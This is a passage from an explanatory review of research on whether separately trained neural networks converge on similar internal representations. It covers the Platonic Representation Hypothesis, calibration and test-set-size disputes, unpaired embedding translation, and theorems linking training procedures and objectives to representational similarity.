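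The best-known example in the original study is a prompt for a metaphor about time. Answers from 25 models appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and had a language model label each metaphor. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, which made weavers less common than sculptors and pickpockets. In a set of answers from 43 models that the original team shared with them, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weavers in only 3.3%. The two clusters were an artifact of reducing the data to two dimensions, but most answers did use the same metaphor. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

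Neither study asked people for answers, and many people would also compare time to a river. Kim and colleagues cite a study that did include people, Wenger and Kenett (2025), which found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The similarity therefore partly reflects what models say by default, and two models that usually give the same metaphor may still differ widely in the others they can produce.

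### What besides shared data could explain the agreement?

Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data or train on text that other companies' models wrote. The second is still an effect of data, but it is a kind of copying. Two models that both learned from ChatGPT's answers would sound alike even if the rest of their training text had nothing in common.

Post-training may also make models behave alike. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes is stronger in models further trained to follow instructions. Wu and others (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models write code that is less varied than the code they trained on, and that this narrowing is worse in models trained on human ratings. This suggests that models don't simply reproduce the distribution of their pretraining data. Developers who reward similar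 qualities, such as a polished and agreeable tone, could therefore push models with different pretraining data toward the same answers.

Architecture can't be ruled out as a cause of the similarity, since nearly all of these models are transformers. But Goel and colleagues studied Mamba models and concluded that switching to such an architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse, which fits how closely the Parc models agreed.

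None of these studies could include overlap in training data as a variable. The nearest substitute is whether two models have the same developer, since a company presumably reuses much of its data from one model to the next. In the regressions by Kim and colleagues, models from the same company agreed only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. If shared data were the main reason for agreement, that gap should be much larger, unless different companies' datasets are almost as similar as the datasets one company uses for successive models.

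## Do models converge even when their training data differ?

Language models from different companies may share much of their training text, so comparing a language model with a vision model trained only on images is a cleaner test of claim B. Huh and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and in 2026 four research teams disputed what the results mean.

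### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training images. They grouped the models by how well each adapted to a benchmark of varied image tasks, then computed the average neighbor overlap within each group. The groups that solved more tasks had more overlap. This fits convergence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because stronger models may also have learned from larger and more similar image collections.

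To compare vision and language models, they measured neighbor overlap on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Language models that predicted web text better overlapped more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also overlapped more with language models. CLIP models overlapped more than the others, but they lost some of that overlap after further training to classify ImageNet photos.

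The highest score was 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbors per item, a vision model and a language model therefore shared an average of 1.6 neighbors, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares two sets of color representations, one built from which colors appear near each other in small photos and the other taken from language models. Both roughly match the arrangement of colors that people perceive. Text and images led to roughly the same structure here, though color is a simple domain with only a few dimensions.

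Huh and colleagues named several limits, including that some information exists in only one modality. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". To test whether missing information reduces overlap, they had a language model shorten detailed image captions to various lengths. Longer captions gave more overlap.

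Special-purpose systems may not converge either. There is little reason for a program that predicts protein structures to share a representation with one that keeps a car in its lane, and each may work best with shortcuts that suit only its own task. In robotics, researchers have not settled on a standard way to represent the world, partly because data is slow and expensive to collect.

The most important limit for claim B is that AI researchers share habits. They often aim for humanlike performance, and they favor designs that run well on the available hardware. Models could therefore become more alike because researchers build them in similar ways, even if nothing about the world makes them converge.

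### Does the trend disappear after calibration?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gives 204 pairs, on the same 1,024 images and captions. They calibrated the scores with their shuffling procedure and computed, for each measure, how strongly the score tracked the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
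| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that lie close together showed no agreement after calibration. More capable models therefore agreed more on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors are.

From this they proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which they call a refinement of the Platonic version: networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. Matching neighbors is a weaker requirement than matching every distance, since two models can have the same neighbors at different distances. Comparisons between video models and language models showed the same pattern, although neighbor overlap rose clearly only for the larger video models.

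The objection from Shi and colleagues that calibrating a maximum over layers can hide a real trend applies here. They checked it in four families of language models by computing the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models:

| Language model family | Raw trend | After calibrating the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
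| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held in Pythia, where raw CKA grew about four times as fast as the threshold with each doubling of model size. In the other three families, the chance baseline grew at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in each of the four families. They conclude that convergence of the global geometry is an open question.

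Their evidence is weak in places. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes, and three models would fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. They also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88.

They also tested the effect of clipping extreme activation values, which Huh and colleagues do before comparing models. With clipping, the middle layers of BLOOMZ had a trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap, measured above the chance level. Without it, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92, so larger models looked less like vision models. This is one family at one depth, but it shows that even the trend in neighbor overlap, which calibration left intact, can depend on a preprocessing choice.

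### Do the models still agree on a larger test set?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argued that 1,024 items are too few to test fine-grained agreement between models. If an item is about a car and the test set contains only one other car, that car will be its nearest neighbor in both models. With a million items, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car, which are both reasonable choices but don't match.

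The team kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the pool of possible neighbors. For DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model from Meta, and OpenLLaMA, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the remaining matches in the largest pools were near-duplicates that the team's filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

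An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance, since two random sets of ten items out of 15 million would almost never overlap. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance is not enough, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Their objection seems right if the hypothesis is that the models share one representation, but it is less of a problem for the weaker claim that the two kinds of model are becoming more alike.

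When the team kept the number of neighbors at 1% of the candidates, the overlap stayed about level as the pool grew. Two models can therefore both place a photo near other vehicles but differ on which vehicles are closest. Koepke and colleagues point out that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is also fairly coarse, because ten neighbors out of 1,024 is about 1%.

Shi and colleagues answer that comparing a fixed number of neighbors is a stricter test in a larger pool. When they enlarged their own set of images, each doubling cut the overlap by about a third between a vision model and a language model, by 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between two Pythia models that differed only in their seed.

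The reply explains the drop, but the drop still matters because pairs of models from the same modality face the same stricter test and lose much less. Koepke and colleagues also describe the larger pool as a test of finer detail, so the two teams mostly disagree about how much fine detail models must share to count as convergent.

Part of the drop in other tests comes from the measure. A photo can have many valid captions, and a caption can fit many photos. Koepke and colleagues used a collection with 11 captions per image and another with 12 images per caption, and the standard measure of overlap fell as they added captions or images, although the models had not changed. They treat this as a flaw in the measure.

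### Newer models no longer follow the line

Huh and colleagues predicted that as language models improved, they would match vision models better. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models, including newer ones, on the original 1,024 items. They fitted a line relating benchmark scores to overlap with DINOv2 for the models from the 2024 study, then used it to predict the newer models' overlap.

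On four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the line's predictions had an R² between −1.75 and −0.58. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time, so the line did worse than guessing the average. The overlap of newer models had leveled off while their benchmark scores kept rising. Excluding post-trained models did not change this conclusion.

The trend did partly continue on HellaSwag and Wikitext, two tests closer to plain text prediction, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49. The original prediction could therefore still be partly right, but these benchmarks are nearly saturated for recent models.

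The team kept the vision model fixed in these tests, so it may have limited the overlap. They saw the same leveling off with all four sizes of DINOv2 they tried, but they did not scale up both kinds of model together. The 2024 study found that overlap also rises with the quality of the vision model, so newer vision models might raise it again.

### Agreement on neighbors without agreement on distances

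Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure, neighbor overlap, with global ones such as CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA also depends on distances, while neighbor overlap ignores them. The loss of the CKA trend could therefore come from either difference.

You et al. separated the two with a global measure that ignores distances, the minimum spanning tree. If each input is a town, the tree is the road network that connects all the towns with the shortest total length, and each direct road between two towns is a link. They built a tree for each model and calculated the share of links that two models had in common.

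On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap and neighbor overlap both generally increased with model size after calibration. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. concluded that models also converge at the global scale on which inputs are related.

Next they made distances count. Each shared neighbor or shared link received the weight

w = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

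where d_X and d_Y are the distance in each model, adjusted for overall scale, and τ sets the tolerance. If the two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and practically zero at τ = 0.01.

At those three settings, the neighbor score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score kept nearly the same shares. These figures are roughly what one would expect if the distances between shared neighbors typically differed by 10% to 20%, so "distances don't converge" slightly overstates how much the absolute numbers differ. But distances in spaces with hundreds of dimensions often vary little, so a 10% difference may not be a close match.

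You and colleagues acknowledge that the score has to fall as the tolerance tightens, but they put more weight on the fact that the effect of model size also faded. Bigger models agreed more on which inputs are related, but the increase was much less clear for exact distances. The same pattern appeared for 143 pairs of video and language models.

The tree measure may be less global than it sounds. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, because any tree without that link could be made shorter by swapping it in for a longer one. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but no trend with size has been established. Tree overlap therefore adds little evidence of convergence beyond the nearest neighbors.

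### Four studies, tests of different strength

Shi and colleagues explain much of the dispute by ranking the tests from strongest to weakest. Two models that agree on all distances between inputs also agree on the order of those distances, from the closest pair to the farthest. Models that agree on that order also have the same neighbor lists and the same spanning tree. None of these steps works in reverse. Huh and colleagues claimed a single shared representation, which is near the top of this ranking, but supported it with neighbor overlap, which is near the bottom.

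Vision and language models disagree about which inputs are closer together. If one model's distances were an unevenly stretched version of the other's, CKA would also be lower even though the order of the distances matched, but this accounts for almost none of the mismatch. Shi and colleagues tested it on 136 pairs by fitting a curve that could bend one model's distances in any way that kept their order. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

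### Translating between text models without a dictionary

The evidence is much stronger when both models read text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied text-embedding models, which turn each passage into a vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They proposed a "strong" version of the hypothesis that is narrower than the original because it covers only networks with the same objective and modality. Under this version, even networks with different data and architectures should have representations so similar that a translation between them can be learned without any matched examples.

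Their method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each of two models, computed from non-overlapping sets of passages. It learns to translate one model's vectors into the other's space under several constraints. A second network must be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, translating a vector there and back must recover the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between vectors.

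The team tested vec2vec on 8,192 new passages, checking whether each translated vector was closest to the target model's vector for the same passage. Random guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 tries. Across 20 translation directions among five models, vec2vec succeeded 82% to 100% of the time.

Six of those 20 directions are weaker evidence because they connect three models built on BERT, whose vectors already matched 99% to 100% of the time without translation. The three probably inherited much of their geometry from this common starting point. In the other 14 directions, the two models had different base networks and their vectors almost never matched without translation, but the method raised the match rate to at least 82%.

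The method also had clear weak spots:

- On medical records, which look nothing like the Wikipedia-based training passages, success between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%.
- To and from CLIP, which learned partly from images, it ranged from 0% to 72%.
- In one direction, with only 10,000 vectors from the source model, it fell to 1%, compared with 81% for 50,000.
- Training was unstable, so the team ran it from several starting points and kept the best.

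Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, criticized the method as compute-intensive and fragile, and showed that a much simpler one works at least as well on nearly all the same pairs. He grouped each model's vectors into 20 clusters, measured how similar the clusters were to each other, and searched for the pairing of clusters across the two models that made these similarities agree best. This is like matching two unlabeled maps by the distances between their big cities. He used the matched clusters to estimate a rotation between the two sets of vectors, then refined it by repeatedly matching nearby vectors.

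This used about 26,000 vectors from each model and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics chip for vec2vec. It found the right match 96% to 100% of the time. For one pair of models, it sometimes settled on a worse solution, with about 90% accuracy, even after he raised the number of clusters to 30.

The map's simplicity matters for the hypothesis because a flexible network might match spaces that have little in common, while a rotation preserves all distances. Dar's final map is only approximately a rotation because he averages several rotations. Still, if such a map moves one model's vectors close to the right places in another, the two models must have similar geometry well beyond each passage's nearest neighbors.

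Translated vectors only partly match their targets. Their cosine similarity to the targets, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged 0.49 to 0.71. Dar notes that these figures understate the resemblance because he first removed the average vector that all of a model's outputs share. The test is also fairly easy in one respect, since a translated vector only has to be closer to its own passage than to 8,191 others, many of them about unrelated topics. Matching would be harder among millions of similar passages, just as it was harder in larger pools for vision and language models.

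Koepke and colleagues also doubt how far such results generalize. They group the translation work with other unpaired matching studies, which they think rely on restricted settings that don't scale to real data with several modalities. The poor results with CLIP support this view. But the criticism doesn't apply to the main finding, which is about models that all read text.

### One modality or two

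The size of the gap between these two cases is easy to lose in the argument about measures. Koepke and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both ran the same tests on each kind of pair:

| Test | Two models of one modality | Vision and language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbor overlap with up to 15 million candidates (Koepke and colleagues) | 0.35–0.62 | 0.008 |
| Loss of overlap when the test set doubles (Shi and colleagues) | 14% for two vision models | about 33% |
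| Rank correlation of all distances on ImageNet photos (Koepke and colleagues) | 0.82–0.95 for two vision models | about 0.55 |

Koepke and colleagues tested whether short captions cause the gap, as Huh and colleagues had suspected. They had a Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photos. Longer captions narrowed the gap up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then made little difference, and the gap was still wide. So missing details explain only part of the gap, and the language models also arrange what they know about a photo differently.

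The team argues that the models disagree in fine detail, and most of its results fit that explanation. Agreement was highest, at 0.75, when the researchers kept only the three directions along which each model's vectors varied most, and it fell as they added the rest. One result fits less well. Among photos of the same category, agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models, but it was only 51% to 58% when the comparison covered all photos together. If the models disagreed only on fine distinctions, the percentage should have been lower within categories.

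Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found that the more frequent a word was, the more the models agreed on its neighbors. The shortfall in agreement shrank roughly as one over the square root of the word's frequency, as sampling error does when a sample grows. This suggests that some disagreement between text models comes from a lack of data and would fade if the models had read more.

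Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar structure doesn't establish a shared picture of reality. They borrow a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone can't determine whether that state represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Likewise, matching kernels show that two models sort inputs alike, but not what either model represents. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis has a more modest reading, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of their observations. The measurements can only support something like this reading.

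When models come from different modalities, even the modest version of the claim holds firmly only for broad categories. Agreement on those categories is far above chance on every test, but it's unclear whether it still grows as models improve. Models of the same modality agree much more closely, and text-embedding models agree closely enough that one model's embeddings can be translated into another's.

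In these comparisons, the models that agree more also have more similar training data, which is a problem for claim B. OpenLLaMA's 3-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight models presumably learned from the same text, and DINOv2 and CLIP both learned from large collections of web images. Vision models and language models, whose training data certainly differ, agree least. Modality changes more than the data, so this doesn't prove that data causes the gap. But the data mixture could still substantially affect what a model learns, as claim C requires.

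## Why would training push different networks toward the same representation?

Separately trained models agree more than chance on which inputs are alike, and in the 2024 data this agreement grew as the models got better. Huh and colleagues proposed three pressures that could cause this and calculated, under idealized assumptions, the representation that networks might be converging on. Other researchers have since proved theorems about simplified networks. For claim A, the important question is whether the resulting representation depends on the architecture.

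### Three proposed pressures

One pressure comes from the number of tasks a network has to perform. Each training example and task constrains the network, so fewer representations can support a thousand tasks than can support ten. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They count next-word prediction as many tasks, since continuing a text can require grammar, arithmetic or geography.

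Adding tasks can only shrink the set of representations that work, because a representation that supports a thousand tasks also supports any ten of them. But the remaining representations need not resemble each other. For example, stretching a layer's activations tenfold along one direction changes the distances between them and often which ones are nearest neighbors. The next layer's weights can undo the stretch and keep every answer the same, so adding tasks can't rule out the stretched layer.

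Larger networks may also converge more because, if one best representation exists, they are more likely to be able to reach it, while two small networks may settle on different approximations. Two experiments support this, and both kept the compared vectors the same size to avoid the inflation that wider layers cause in CKA. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 to match patches from the top and bottom halves of a photo. The representations, always 64 numbers long, became more alike as the hidden layers grew from 64 to 8,192 units, and also as the training data increased. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, saw a similar trend in small classifiers with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units.

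In both experiments, the paired networks had the same design, data and objective. The results suggest that large networks trained the same way end up more alike than small ones do, but they don't show whether two large networks of different kinds have the same optimum. Huh and colleagues assume that a best representation exists, and for networks with different objectives their argument also requires the objectives to have similar optima. Among the 162 public vision models that Mahner and colleagues compared, larger ones did not share more of their dimensions with the rest.

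The remaining pressure is toward simplicity. A network with a billion weights can fit the same data in a huge number of ways, and Huh and colleagues suggest that training favors simple fits, more strongly in bigger networks. Their argument rests on earlier research, and they did not test whether simplicity causes convergence. Developers create some of this preference deliberately, for example with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. Some of it seems to come from the training algorithm itself. Some pressure of this kind seems necessary, since tasks alone can't rule out the stretched layer.

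### What an ideal learner would converge to

Huh and colleagues worked out which representation one kind of learner ends up with in an idealized world. That world is a sequence of separate events, some of which tend to happen close together. P(a, b) is the probability that two nearby moments contain events a and b, and P(a) is how often a occurs overall.

A contrastive learner trains on pairs of events and has to tell positive pairs, which occurred close together, from negative pairs, which are two events drawn independently. It gives each event a vector f(a), and the inner product ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ is its score for how likely the pair is to be positive. The best possible scores follow in three steps:

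1. Let q be the share of training pairs that are positive. Positive pairs of a and b then make up q · P(a, b) of the training pairs, and negative pairs of a and b make up (1 − q) · P(a)P(b).
2. The correct odds that a pair is positive are the ratio of these two quantities, and the ideal score is the logarithm of the odds.
3. Splitting the logarithm into two parts gives

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] + log [ q / (1 − q) ]

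The part that depends on a and b is their pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is positive when the two events occur together more often than chance would predict and negative when they do so less often. The other part is the same for every pair, so the learner's kernel is the PMI plus a constant.

To extend this to images and text, suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and the same is true of captions. A learner trained on the pictures and another trained on the captions therefore end up with the same kernel.

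A small example has four equally frequent events that form two pairs of partners: thunder and lightning, and a whistling kettle and steam. Each event has a frequency of 0.25, so two independent draws give any particular pair with probability 0.0625. In corpus 1, partners often occur together. In corpus 2, they occur together half as often, and each event occurs more often near another instance of itself.

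| Pair | Probability, corpus 1 | PMI | Probability, corpus 2 | PMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An event and itself | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Partners | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| Unrelated events | 0.025 | −0.92 | 0.025 | −0.92 |

If training uses five positive pairs for every two negative ones, the constant is log 2.5, or 0.92. In corpus 1, an event then scores 1.39 with itself and with its partner, and 0 with unrelated events. Thunder and lightning can both have the vector (1.18, 0), and the kettle and steam can both have (0, 1.18). In corpus 2, an event scores 1.79 with itself but 0.69 with its partner, so the cosine similarity between the vectors for thunder and lightning falls from 1 to 0.39.

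This calculation does not depend on the number of layers, their width, or the choice between attention and recurrence. A transformer and a Mamba model that both reached the optimum would have the same kernel, and changing the corpus would change it for both. This is a clear argument for claim A, but it supports claim B only if the two training sets record the same events at the same rates, as the pictures and captions do here.

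The two corpora also show how a measure can miss an effect of the data. Each event has the same nearest neighbor in both (for example, thunder's is lightning), so the nearest-neighbor overlap between the two ideal models is 1, but their CKA is about 0.85.

Besides the data, the developer's choices of how close together two events must be to count as a positive pair, and what share of the pairs are positive, also affect the representation. The loss matters too, since other contrastive objectives can have different optima.

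### What the result assumes

The calculation holds only for one-to-one observations, and real captions are not one-to-one. Huh and colleagues suggest that the similarity two models can reach is then limited by how much information their inputs share and by each model's capacity.

The network also has to be able to produce the ideal scores, and sometimes no set of vectors gives them. If half of the training pairs in corpus 1 are positive, the constant is zero and the sixteen scores add up to about −3.6. But the scores from any set of vectors add up to the squared length of the vectors' sum, which can't be negative. Huh and colleagues proved that some constant makes the scores possible if the probabilities vary smoothly enough, a condition they acknowledge is somewhat strict. They expect that convergence does not require an exact fit.

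Finally, the learner has to train to the optimum, with enough data to estimate the true probabilities accurately. Real models stop training earlier and see few examples of rare events, which may be why text models' representations of rarer words are less similar.

Bangachev and colleagues describe the shared target as a short list of attributes for each input, such as "animal", "furry" and "pet" for a dog. In their model, a network's vector for an input is a weighted sum of attribute vectors, plus noise. The lists are the same for every network, but the weights, attribute vectors and noise depend on each network's training data, objective and architecture. If the noise is small and the attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular, two inputs get a high inner product only when they share many attributes. Strong models would then agree on neighbors but not on exact distances, which is the pattern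 Gröger and colleagues reported.

This account explains why agreement might be mostly local, but it assumes the shared lists, so it can't explain why separate networks would discover the same attributes. There is some evidence that they do, as the features Bangachev and colleagues extracted with sparse autoencoders usually agreed more across models than the original vectors did.

### When equal predictions imply equal representations

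Language models learn by predicting tokens and not by sorting pairs, but a related argument applies to them. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x). It also has a vector g(y) for every possible next token y, and it computes

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

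log [ p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x) ] = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂))

Suppose f(x) has two numbers, and the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.5 and "ran" and "slept" 0.25 each. The inner products of f(x) with g(sat) − g(ran) and with g(sat) − g(slept) must then both be log 2, or about 0.69. If the token vectors are known, these two equations determine both numbers in f(x).

Another model with the same probabilities has to satisfy the same equations with its own token vectors. Each model's f(x) can therefore be computed from the other's by a linear map that is the same for every text. Roeder and colleagues proved this in general and called the property linear identifiability. If the representation has M numbers, the proof needs M linearly independent token differences, and so at least M + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 numbers. A standard ResNet-50 trained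 on ImageNet has too few categories, with only 1,000 for the 2,048 numbers before its last layer.

This guarantee is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because a linear map can change distances and nearest neighbors. The proof also covers only the last layer before the output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much closer to linear maps of each other than the earlier layers.

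In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved that a classifier can also recover the hidden factors that produced its data, such as an object's position or color, up to a linear map. Their proof assumes that each class has a central point on a sphere, each example's factors are scattered around the center of its class, and a one-to-one function turns the factors into an image. It also requires enough well-spread classes and a classifier that fully minimizes the usual loss, cross-entropy.

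The result doesn't require the usual labels, so networks that learned different labels for the same images could still end up with the same factors. Real image collections may not be scattered this neatly, though. The task also had a strong effect among the Taskonomy models, which is a reason not to expect the result to extend to every objective.

### Nearly equal predictions

No two trained models have exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail when the probabilities differ even slightly. They started with a model that gives nearly all the probability to the correct label and places each input's vector close to that label's vector. They then built a second model by shuffling the positions of the labels and moving each group of inputs along with its label. The second model also gives nearly all the probability to the correct label, but no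 linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

They measured the gap between the two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. As they made the label vectors longer and the models more confident, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the average correlation between the two representations after the best linear matching never rose above 0.001. It would be 1 if a linear map connected the models.

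This is consistent with the proof by Roeder and colleagues because the proof uses every ratio of probabilities, including those between very unlikely answers. A model that is almost certain a photo shows a cat gives "spaceship" and "chair" tiny probabilities. The ratio between them hardly affects the loss or the KL divergence, but it helps determine the representation.

The result weakens the capacity argument, because two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different representations. It also means that the Parc language models need not have similar representations, even though their predictions match closely.

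The example from trained networks is less convincing than the proof. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10. In one run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. The two runs had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Each representation also had only two numbers, far fewer than in a normal network, which made it hard to place ten categories so that related ones were all neighbors.

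Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between predictions that gives weight to unlikely answers. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of numbers in each representation. The bound is informative only when 2Mε is below 1, which requires ε below about 0.00065 when M is 768.

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied a similar problem for abstract machines that take in actions, keep a hidden state and produce outputs. If the hidden states can take any form, two machines with the same behavior may have no common simplified form, even approximately. If the state is a vector and every step changes it linearly, the smallest machines for nearly equal behaviors map onto a common one, with an error proportional to the difference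 in behavior. The linear result supports convergence in neural networks only to the extent that their layers contain such linear machines, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found one.

### How training chooses among equally good solutions

Networks can make the same predictions with different internal representations. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes w₂ · w₁ · x, and the right answer is 4x plus random noise. Setting (w₁, w₂) to (1, 4), (2, 2) or (4, 1) gives equally good predictions, but the value in the middle of the network, w₁x, is x, 2x or 4x. In a wider network, every direction in a layer can be scaled in a similar way, and different scalings stretch the layer's geometry differently.

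Which solution training reaches depends on the procedure:

- With infinitely small steps on all the data, known as gradient flow, w₁² − w₂² never changes. A network that starts with a difference of 15 ends at (4, 1), and one that starts with a difference of 0 ends at (2, 2), so the seed decides.
- Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 17 for (1, 4) and (4, 1) but 8 for (2, 2), so training ends near (2, 2) from any of these starting points.
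- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes larger steps on small random batches. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty on the average squared size of the gradient. For these three solutions, that penalty is also proportional to w₁² + w₂², so it too favors (2, 2).

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) extends the last case to deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. The two networks can differ in depth, width and starting weights. Each sits between fixed matrices that stand for the rest of a larger model. Ziyin and Chuang proved that if both networks minimize the loss plus the gradient penalty, every layer of one has the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. Almost all solutions that minimize the loss alone lack this property.

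Ziyin and Chuang conclude that SGD's hidden penalty causes the convergence in their model, and that none of the previously proposed mechanisms does. Their explanation may differ from the simplicity argument partly in wording, since the penalty's preference for small gradients and activations could be called a preference for simplicity. It clearly differs from the capacity argument, because the theorem holds for any network wide enough to compute the right answer. The proof therefore can't explain why larger models would agree more.

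The networks that the abstract describes as trained on "different data" learn the same target values from the same examples, but each receives the inputs through its own reversible linear transformation. This is closer to two views of one dataset than to two datasets, and Ziyin and Chuang cite an earlier finding that models trained on completely unrelated data do not align. The proof also requires the network's remaining errors to be independent of the input, which is not true of a real model because some inputs are harder than others.

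Shi and colleagues studied training without SGD's penalty in a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another. They proved that under gradient flow, two runs with different random starting weights almost surely have a CKA below 1. More data doesn't help, because the starting weights determine how the representation is stretched. With weight decay, or with the same matrix used for both steps, all the best solutions for a given dataset have the same distances between representations.

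Their experiments with this autoencoder mostly matched the theorem. With neither safeguard, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbors, distances or CKA at any finite amount of data, and none of 500 did with unlimited data. With weight decay, a shared matrix or very small starting weights, the runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more examples. In this case, the dataset determines the representation only if the training procedure favors one stretch over another.

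### Different objectives on the same data

Shi and colleagues also compared two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in a simplified world with a finite number of inputs. Both objectives have a single best solution, but not the same one. If D is the squared distance between two inputs for the InfoNCE learner, the spectral learner's squared distance approaches

2(1 − exp(−D / 2t))

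as the data grows, where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The formula bends the distances but keeps their order, so the two learners have identical neighbor lists while CKA stays below 1 however much data there is. Changing the objective while keeping the data fixed therefore produces the pattern of shared neighbors without shared distances.

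In simulations of this world, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all distances among eight inputs with up to about 270 million examples. With about 17 billion, close to the amount the researchers had predicted, 94 pairs agreed.

Shi and colleagues then trained ordinary image networks, which fall outside the theorems' assumptions, using CIFAR-5m, a much larger set of images in the style of CIFAR-10. Several predictions failed. On 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks disagreed even on neighbor lists, by more than a tolerance set in advance. If the formula had held, a curve that kept the order of the distances would have removed all the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, but it removed only 15%.

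The predictions about the training procedure were somewhat more accurate. With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances at 250,000 images, as the theorem suggests. The researchers predicted that agreement on neighbor lists would be unreliable without weight decay, but all 96 pairs agreed on those too. They also expected small or balanced starting weights to make runs agree on distances under a close equivalent of gradient flow, but this happened in only one of four tests.

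Real networks can therefore be more alike than the theory predicts when they share an objective, and less alike when they don't. The mismatch across objectives is the more serious problem for Betker's claim, because those networks trained on the same kind of images and still differed in which images they placed close together.

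## When does the same data produce different models?

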